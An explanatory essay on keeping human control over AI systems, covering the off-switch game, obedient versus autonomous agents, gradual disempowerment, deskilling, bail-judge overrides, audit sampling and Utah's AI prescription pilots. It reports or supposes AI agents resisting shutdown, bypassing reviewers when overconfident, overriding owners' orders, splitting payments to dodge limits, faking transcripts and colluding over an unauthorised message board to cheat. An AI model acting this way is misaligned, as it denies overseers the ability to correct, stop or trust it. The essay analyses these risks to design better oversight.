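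The law leaves the choice of overseer to each organisation. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who this person is, and that in many companies it is an existing employee or a former one rehired as a contractor. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks the Act focuses too much on the link between one person and one machine. In her view, overseers also need colleagues who will challenge them and regular contact with the system's developers and the people it affects. A Dutch official who had spoken to a few of the parents might have realised much sooner that they were not criminals, but she would still have needed someone with the power to change the rule.

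## Keeping the power to correct or stop an AI system

Steering a system means setting its goals, revising them and halting the system if necessary. An official who repays one family harmed by a rule leaves the rule in force, and changing it would be steering. The owners of the lending business steer their agent when they forbid it to threaten late payers with court, or when they close its bank account, but rewriting one letter to a late payer only corrects a single answer.

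The accuracy experiments provide little evidence about what happens when people can change an AI system's aims or shut it down. Nearly all of those that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 tested the review of individual cases instead.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

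- act immediately, bypassing the human;
- propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't finish a job while it is off. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that this reason disappears if the human always decides correctly, allowing the action only if it is good for her and stopping it if it is bad. Waiting for her decision is then never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

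Suppose the lending agent wants to launch a new kind of loan, which would earn $10,000 with probability 0.9 and lose $50,000 with probability 0.1. In thousands of dollars, launching it without a check is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

A reviewer who never erred would stop only the bad launches, so her check would raise the value to 9. Now suppose she errs at a rate *e*, whether the launch is good or bad. She blocks a share *e* of the good launches and lets through a share *e* of the bad ones, so the value is

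9 × (1 − *e*) − 5 × *e* = 9 − 14*e*

This is more than 4 whenever *e* is below 5/14, or about 36 percent. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time raises the value from $4,000 to $6,200, even though the share of correct decisions falls from the agent's 90 percent to 80 percent. She blocks many good launches, but each one blocked costs only $10,000, and she prevents most of the $50,000 losses.

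The result depends on the size of the loss and on what the reviewer can see.

| Situation | Value without a check | Value with a reviewer who errs 20% of the time | The check pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad launch loses $50,000 | $4,000 | $6,200 | 36% |
| A bad launch loses $10,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | 10% |

When gains and losses are the same size, a reviewer whose errors are independent of the agent's is worth having only if the reviewer is more accurate than the agent. In that case, the argument from accuracy is correct about this kind of check.

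The check also fails if the reviewer sees only what the agent shows her and its reports make good and bad launches look alike. If she blocks one launch in five, she blocks the same share of each kind, and the value falls by 20 percent, from $4,000 to $3,200. Her best option is then to approve everything, so the check adds nothing. Partial information can be enough to make the check useful, though. If she catches a share *c* of bad launches and wrongly blocks a share *f* of good ones, her check adds 5*c* − 9*f* thousand dollars. With *f* at 20 percent, the check adds value if she catches more than 36 percent of the bad launches.

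An AI can also inform people by choosing when to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a game in which the AI knows something about the situation that the human can't see. If the AI asks only when the situation is dangerous, the human can infer the danger from being asked. If it also asks in safe situations, she learns nothing from being asked and has to give the same response in both cases. Asking also has a downside, so an AI that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks rarely and for good reason.

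### Errors about when to ask

People may also be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how error-prone she is. With β at 10 and *U* in thousands of dollars, she would allow 73 percent of the good launches but less than 1 percent of the bad ones. She would be right only 76 percent of the time, yet the check would be worth about $6,500, more than with the reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time.

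None of this helps if the agent misjudges its own chance of failure. Suppose it estimates a 1 percent chance of a bad launch when the true chance is 10 percent. It would calculate that launching immediately is worth $9,400 and that waiting for the reviewer, who is right 80 percent of the time, is worth $7,820, so it would bypass her. At the true 10 percent, waiting is worth $2,200 more than launching. An agent that applies the argument from accuracy to itself will therefore be hardest to stop when it is overconfident, which is when stopping it matters most. The owners should not let the agent's estimate determine whether the switch works.

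Designers can't solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants has more reason to wait but does less good, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Some people should also not be able to switch a system off. The researchers give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, who should not be able to turn it off.

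The game covers a single decision in which the human's response is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and others showing that private information can lead an agent to resist shutdown even when its goals match the human's. For example, an agent that has read a contract its owner hasn't seen might expect her to stop a good plan by mistake. The original result is therefore a reason to build agents that remain unsure of their goals, but it doesn't guarantee that such agents will accept correction.

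### When an obedient system does worse

An agent that always obeys will carry out its owner's mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses past orders to infer what the human wants and acts on that. The paper calls the second robot's gain over the first its autonomy advantage. If the second robot's model of the human is correct and it makes the best use of her orders, the advantage is never negative. It is zero on every order only if obeying is always best, which happens when the human never makes a mistake.

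Suppose an owner chooses between a gentle and a firm letter for each of 100 late payers, and in her haste she picks the wrong one 20 times. An agent that has learned what she wants will disobey her in those 20 cases and send the right letter every time. Lewis Goldberg found a similar effect when formulas fitted to clinicians' judgments predicted better than the clinicians. When people make more errors, the agent can eventually gain more by disobeying them, but it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are weaker evidence of it.

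If the agent's model of the owner is wrong, the gain can become a loss. Suppose 30 of her gentle letters went to people in serious trouble. Each letter brought in $20 less than a firm one would have, but she would have paid $50 to spare the person. If the agent assumes she cares only about money, it will treat these orders as mistakes too and send 30 firm letters instead, at a net cost to her of $900. Even if correcting her 20 real slips is worth $20 each, she ends up $500 worse off than with an obedient agent. Her accounts would still show a gain, because the agent collected $1,000 more.

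In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually gained the full advantage over a robot that simply obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

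They also suggest a way to detect missing features. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each order taken by itself. A model with the right features nearly always can, so a robot whose model often can't should keep obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. That conclusion depends on how good the models are, so it could change as they improve, but a test of the agent's accuracy at collecting money would not show that it had changed.

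### Many sensible delegations

Everything so far concerns one system and its owners. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over tasks that AI does better, and the institutions that now depend on people would need them less.

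Much of people's influence comes from being needed. A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them content and let them be heard, and it would have much less reason if its taxes came from AI profits instead. AI could also shape culture and opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Changes in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce each other. The researchers conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

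Individually sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose 1,000 lenders could each gain $1 million by handing their business to AI agents, but each handover costs every lender $2,000 because fewer people are left who could run a lender in a crisis. Each lender is $998,000 better off if it delegates, whatever the others do. If they all delegate, each gains $1 million but loses $2 million. A study of any one lender would still correctly find that it was better off delegating.

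Experiments with simulated agents give some support to the idea that serving one person well can weaken others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an AI assistant working for one user reduced a bystander's influence over what happened next in 27 to 96 percent of randomly generated environments, depending on the conditions. Nobody had told the assistant to do this. These were small artificial worlds, so the percentages can't be applied to societies, but the experiments show that an assistant can have this effect without being hostile to anyone.

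In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out people's reactions. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects conflict, political movements and differences between countries to redirect or reverse the process. California's decision to take Waymo off its freeways and the public quarrel of November 2026 are small examples of this kind of resistance. However, conflict can also speed up delegation, for instance if two rival armies each hand over decisions for fear that the other will do so first.

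Other critics say the argument skips steps. If AI systems do what their users want, citizens could ask them how to protect their own influence. Shareholders would still own companies, and a politician could win votes by promising to put people's needs ahead of the machines'. Defenders of the argument reply that those who put human influence first may lose out to competitors who don't. Nobody has good evidence yet on how strong that competitive pressure would be.

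Some kinds of delegation to AI might spread influence more evenly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews simulations in which AI delegates gave people more equal influence and satisfied minorities more often. It also describes potential problems, including inequality that could discourage people from adopting such delegates. The effect probably depends on whom the delegates serve and whether people can dismiss them.

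### Whether people can take a task back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment. People who depend on AI, or temporarily lose control of it, are permanently disempowered only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Formal authority alone doesn't give them such a means. A minister may have the legal right to switch off the system that pays pensions, but can't sensibly use that right if there is no other way to pay them.

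Being able to reverse a delegation is valuable even when the delegation is a good bet. Suppose handing over a business has an 80 percent chance of gaining $2 million a year for ten years and a 20 percent chance of losing $3 million a year. If the owners can't go back, the handover is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = $10 million

If they can see after one year which case they are in, and go back if it is the bad one, it is worth

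0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 3 = $15.4 million

The owners should therefore be willing to pay up to $5.4 million to keep the old staff, records and suppliers available. This calculation fails if the harm appears only after the fallback is gone. For example, if the owners dismiss the old staff after a year and the losses begin in the third year, they can no longer use the fallback they paid for.

Designers can apply the same idea to an agent's actions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes penalising any first action that permanently removes future options, as part of a proof that an agent will allow people to switch it off. Outside a formal model, the penalty can be hard to apply because almost every action removes some option. The lending agent's owners would have to decide which losses count. They might let the agent change interest rates freely, since it can change them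 back, but require it to get permission before deleting records or signing a ten-year lease.

### Skill loss

People can't take a task back from an AI system if they have forgotten how to do it or never learned. The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent after.

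The patients in the two periods differed, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures showed no statistically significant fall, which it argues is hard to square with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main result, and the study may have been too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas found did not change, but these are rare.

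*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
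| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly from start to end after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower at the end, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. That interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31 percent lower odds, but not a smaller one. The two studies also used different AI systems and different measures. The Norwegian experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this kind of skill loss as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

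Randomized experiments give stronger evidence about a different problem, that people learn less when AI does the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In their second experiment, which corrected a flaw in the first, these participants solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for people who never had the assistant. Those who said they had mostly asked it for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these last two groups may partly reflect differences that already existed between them.

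The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so the results can't show what happens to a surgeon or a loan officer over ten years. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help did worse once that help was removed.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to approve one step after another and eventually stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work itself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because people must take over when a machine fails, but relying on the machine leaves them less prepared to do so. Much of the paper's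 evidence comes from users' own reports or from earlier kinds of automation, so it supports the proposed mechanism better than any estimate of how large the effect is.

The argument from accuracy could become true if reviewers lose their skill. In the example of the new loan, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time adds $2,200. If years of approving the agent's plans reduce her accuracy to 60 percent, the value with her check is $3,400, $600 less than without it. A new study would then correctly find that she makes the results worse, but it would not show that delegation had caused her decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, building pauses into the agent's work so that people can think, and giving people regular practice at the task.

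### The costs of keeping control

When doctors practise without AI to keep their skills, some patients get a less effective examination. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If doctors at a hospital with those detection rates did every tenth colonoscopy without AI, they would miss adenomas in one to two more patients out of every hundred. The hospital might accept that so that its doctors could manage if the system failed, but it should tell patients what it is doing.

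Delay can also use up the benefit of a check. If waiting for the reviewer cuts the profit on a good launch from $10,000 to $7,000, the value with her check is

0.9 × 0.8 × 7 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 4.04

which is barely more than launching immediately. When a self-driving car has half a second to brake, a check would be worse than useless, though people can still steer the whole fleet, as Waymo and its regulators do.

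The most direct drawback of human oversight is wrong decisions. The reviewer who raised the value of the agent's launches also blocked 18 good ones in every hundred. If each good launch were a treatment that cured a patient, those 18 patients would have good reason to object, and whether the check was justified would depend entirely on how much harm the bad treatments did. Halting a whole system can be worse. A hospital that switches off a good diagnostic system after one highly publicised mistake may harm more patients than the system did.

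The people who control an AI system may also misuse it. Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a group of people could use AI systems to seize power and disempower everyone else. Human control always means control by particular people, and a system that obeys its owner perfectly will do so even if its owner is a dictator. Someone who fears this more than AI errors has a reason to want a system that refuses some orders. But if nobody can redirect the system, nobody can correct it if its refusals turn out to be wrong.

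Separating the power to halt a system from the power to change its goals reduces the risk of misuse. Suppose two officials each have a 1 percent chance of trying to misuse a system in a given year, and each would notice a real emergency 90 percent of the time, independently of the other. If either can change its goals alone, the chance of misuse is about 2 percent, but if both must agree, it is 0.01 percent. Changing the goals should therefore require both officials. Either should be able to halt the system alone, because at least one of them will notice 99 percent of emergencies, while both will notice only 81 percent. This arrangement protects people much less if both officials answer to the same superior. It also makes wrongful halts more likely, so the system needs a safe way to stop and somebody who can keep essential work going until it restarts.

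## Reviewing each decision or auditing the whole system

An official can halt a failing system only if someone notices the failure. A loan officer who checks each application and an auditor who studies a year of lending will notice different failures. The accuracy findings are almost entirely about people in the loan officer's position, who see an AI system's answer on one case and then decide that case.

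A loan officer who reviews each case may well spot an extra zero in an applicant's income and act before the bank lends any money. But if the model refuses 12 percent of applicants in one neighbourhood and 8 percent in another, although the two groups have similar incomes and debts, each refusal may still look reasonable to her.

A system auditor will probably never open the file with the extra zero, but she can compare applicants from each neighbourhood. If she compares only 100 from each, the gap of 4 points is no bigger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 from each, the gap is about three times its standard error, and chance is an unlikely explanation. She can then have the bank change the model or stop using it, which affects every later applicant.

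| | Case review | System audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer sees | One case and the system's answer | Samples, totals, rules and complaints |
| What she can change | That decision | The rules, the goal, or whether anyone uses the system |
| How fast she can act | Usually before the decision takes effect | Days to years afterwards |
| A single odd case | Can catch it, given time and information | Misses it unless it falls in the sample |
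| A systematic bias | Rarely sees it | Can see it in the totals |
| A wrong goal | Rarely sees it, because each decision serves the goal | Can see it by measuring something other than the system's score |
| Slow drift | Rarely sees it | Can see it by comparing one period with another |

The hospital algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness allows a rough comparison between reviewing each decision and auditing the whole system. Doctors deciding case by case corrected little of its racial gap, while researchers who looked at all the patients together found the cause.

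### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judges received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

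A judge may override a recommendation because she is stricter or more lenient than the algorithm's designers, which does not make her a worse forecaster. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, counting how many released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again. To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, they used the records of judges who released almost everyone below a given risk score. They could make this comparison because cases were assigned to judges almost at random.

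At the same release rate, 90 percent of the judges had more misconduct than the algorithm would have had, and 10 percent had less. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than random choice, though the standard error is 14 percentage points.

The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would have freed 17 more people per 100 defendants and led to one or two more cases of misconduct.

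These results depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. With no assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent. Under a more conservative version of the method, the share is still at least 87 percent. The judges also generally decided from the report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Judges who had time to question defendants might do better.

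The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. The others also overreacted to bad news. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed.

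Skill explains part of the difference between judges, since those who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second. But the estimates for individual judges were too noisy for a court to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override the algorithm. Public pressure is not a substitute for selecting judges by skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more of the recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

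This finding is strong evidence against letting every judge override the algorithm at will. It also came from what was effectively a system audit. No judge could have discovered from her own cases that a lottery would have done better, because she never learned how the people she jailed would have behaved if released.

### Limits on overrides

An institution can keep reviewing each case but limit the allowed reasons for an override. Suppose a bank's officers overrule its model 300 times in a year and record why, and the bank later learns which overrides were correct.

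| Reason for the override | Overrides | Officer was right | Officer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the file | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Recent change of job | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| General impression of the applicant | 200 | 70 | 130 |

Together, the overrides lead to ten more wrong decisions than the model would have made alone. If the bank accepts only the first two reasons, its officers correct 75 wrong decisions and change 25 correct ones to wrong ones. To check whether officers were right to refuse applicants the model approved, the bank would have to lend to some of them anyway. It should also expect some officers to start citing a change of job when they are acting on a general impression.

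The list of permitted reasons for an override can favor one outcome. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the officers who prepared the reports could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. When they did, in about 8 percent of cases, they nearly always recommended detention. A fair list would also include reasons for leniency, such as a newly available treatment place.

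A list can't include problems that nobody foresaw. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a software fault caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. A strict list might have stopped them from acting on their doubts, so reviewers also need a way to report unlisted problems to someone who can investigate.

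### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor who cannot read every file has to take a sample. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

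| Cases checked, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A benefits agency that decides a million claims a year could check 500 decisions, find no mistakes, and still be making 6,000 a year. The true number may be far lower, but a sample of 500 is too small to show that.

The bound also assumes that the auditor chose the cases at random and recognised every failure, that the system has not changed since, and that errors in different cases are independent. If the errors in any two cases have a correlation of 0.01, 500 cases carry about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.6 percent to roughly 3.6 percent.

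Auditors can also reject a good system by chance. Suppose a bank checks 100 decisions every quarter and withdraws its model if more than five are wrong. A model with a true error rate of 3 percent would have about an 8 percent chance of failing each check and a 29 percent chance of failing at least one in a year. The bank would do better to treat a bad quarter as a reason to check more decisions. The accuracy experiments do not measure such mistakes, so they are not evidence for or against audits.

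### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah moves from reviewing each case to auditing the system within a year. It began in October 2026 and lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. The system uses facial images and clinical data to choose from preapproved treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). It offers adults only topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

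The table applies the sampling formula to each stage. It assumes that the daily reviews cover every prescription and that the weekly sample contains 20 cases, a made-up figure.

| Stage | What a physician does | Upper bound if she finds no failures |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Next 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | 0.6% |
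| Until 5 October 2027 | Reviews a sample every week | 0.4% after 40 weeks |

In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription, but in later stages she can only correct it after it has been issued. For a cream that a patient can stop using, faster treatment usually justifies a day's delay in correcting a mistake. The same delay could be fatal with a drug that causes severe bleeding.

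The pilot cannot rule out rare failures. A physician checking 20 cases a week would need about 29 years to check 30,000. The weekly samples are better at catching a sudden change. If a software update made 5 percent of prescriptions unsuitable, a sample of 20 would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the update affected only 1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent.

"Failure" here has to mean something worse than a physician's disagreement. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4 percent, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients would be less than 2 percent. Four disagreements in 100 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9 percent.

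In another pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce set the required level of agreement with physicians in advance. A physician must review the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy and agree with more than 98 percent of them. The next 1,000 are reviewed after they go to the pharmacy, with more than 99 percent agreement required, and monthly random samples follow. A system with which physicians disagree 4 percent of the time would have about a 3 percent chance of passing the first test. The same threshold might not suit a system that chooses acne creams, because that choice may leave more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing a drug the patient already takes.

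### Labels, access and the authority to withdraw

An auditor also needs some way to tell which decisions were wrong. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Doctronic, a third company in Utah, uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. In the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician did not approve a renewal, a second physician reviewed it. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

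The AI's apparent error rate is therefore either 9 or 3 percent, depending on which physicians' opinions count. The second physicians reviewed only renewals the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. They might have objected to some of the renewals the first physicians approved. A fairer audit would give the second physicians a random mix of approved and questioned cases without identifying which were which.

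Auditors need access to records as much as they need labels. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* explains that the state bases its audits on the reports each agreement requires. Legion, for example, must report monthly on renewals, agreement with physicians, complaints and harm to patients. A state that receives only totals can't tell whether a company left out a failure, so it needs to choose records at random and ask some patients directly what happened. Auditors of an AI agent should also keep its logs where the agent can't edit them, since some transcripts from OpenAI's agents in July 2026 turned out to be fake.

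Finally, someone must have the authority to act on what the audit finds. Utah can end an agreement at any time. California had similar authority over Waymo and used it to bar the company's driverless cars from freeways. Such authority can have gaps. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device that needs federal review.

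### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Green, who criticised laws that rely on a human reviewer, proposes that institutions justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that their planned oversight will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and institutions could not use the algorithm without approval.

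Under this proposal, an agency would have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes, not just promise that a person will check each case. It could test them by slipping 200 known mistakes into their ordinary work. If they corrected only 60, the agency would have to improve the review or find another safeguard. A court with results like those of Angelova and colleagues would struggle to justify unlimited overrides.

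Utah has had a dispute about this kind of advance scrutiny. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Board (2026) complained that the state had gone ahead with Doctronic's pilot without consulting the board, and wanted medical professionals to review all such proposals before the pilots start. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complicated cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. The department's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out the state's current procedure, which includes outside reviewers with clinical experience and a test in which officials try to make the product fail. Nolla worked with the Medical Board before launching. Green's proposal goes further by also requiring public approval of the algorithm.

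Advance review also takes time, during which the old system goes on making mistakes. The benefits agency whose officials get 20,000 claims wrong a year, against 1,000 for the AI, would make almost 1,600 extra mistakes for each month of delay. Meanwhile, it could run the AI alongside its officials without acting on the AI's decisions, and compare the two sets of results. This would also supply some of the evidence Green asks for. But an advance review covers only the model reviewed, so if the supplier replaced that model six months later, the agency would have to repeat at least part of the review.

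### Reviewing the actions that people cannot undo

People cannot review everything an AI agent does because, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, agents produce plans, messages and tool commands faster than anyone can read them. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

The owners of the lending business can instead review only costly or irreversible actions. Suppose their agent sends 50,000 letters and files 200 lawsuits a year. One letter in 100 contains a mistake that costs $5 to fix, and one lawsuit in 50 is against the wrong person and costs $20,000. A reviewer catches half of the mistakes.

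| | Cost of reviewing each | Cost of reviewing all | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | $10 | $500,000 | $1,250 |
| Lawsuits | $50 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

The owners should let the agent send letters without approval and check a sample later. They should require a reviewer's approval for every lawsuit, unless she wrongly stops so many good ones that the gain from review disappears. She would have about four decisions a week instead of nearly a thousand, so she would be less likely to approve them without reading. Her opinion must also be able to change what the agent does, as Shah and colleagues showed with boundary regret.

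Legion's pilot selects cases in a similar way. The AI must pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. But if the AI fails to detect that a patient is suicidal, a clinician will not see them, so an audit should also sample the cases that the AI did not pass on.

The owners should not leave the agent to decide which of its own actions need approval. They could have the bank refuse any payment above $10,000 that lacks a person's signature. They would also need a limit on the daily total, because the agent could otherwise split a $100,000 payment into ten of $10,000.

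### Late audits and AI auditors

The longer the gap between audits, the more harm a fault can do. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 letters a week and an update makes it threaten the wrong customer in 5 percent of them. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any time and the next audit always finds it, the agent will send an average of about 325 wrong letters before a quarterly audit, and about 25 before a weekly one. If the auditors wait for loans to default, they may need two years to notice that the agent has begun lending to the wrong people. They could detect the problem sooner by tracking missed first payments, but these are only a proxy for default.

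A late audit may also find that the mistakes have spread. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects the training of later systems. If a company trains its next model on actions that users approved, it may reward mistakes that tired users let through. The next model would keep what it had learned even if the company withdrew the old one.

Companies can audit sooner and more widely by using another AI system, which can read every letter, as no team of people could. But the auditor is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent takes a million actions a year and gets 1,000 wrong. An auditor that catches 95 percent of the mistakes leaves 50. If half the mistakes are of a kind that both systems make, and the auditor catches none of those and 95 percent of the rest, it leaves 525.

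The auditor's reports would not reveal those 525 mistakes. Planting known mistakes would measure how well the auditor catches the kinds people have thought of, but it would miss a shared blind spot that nobody suspects. People would have to check a random sample of the actions the auditor passed. With 525 mistakes in a million actions, they would need to read about 5,700 actions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.

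An auditor built on a different company's model may share fewer blind spots with the agent. The owners should also prevent the two systems from exchanging messages, because OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to share ways of cheating. The sample that people read must still come from a record of actions that neither system can alter, such as the bank's own payment records.
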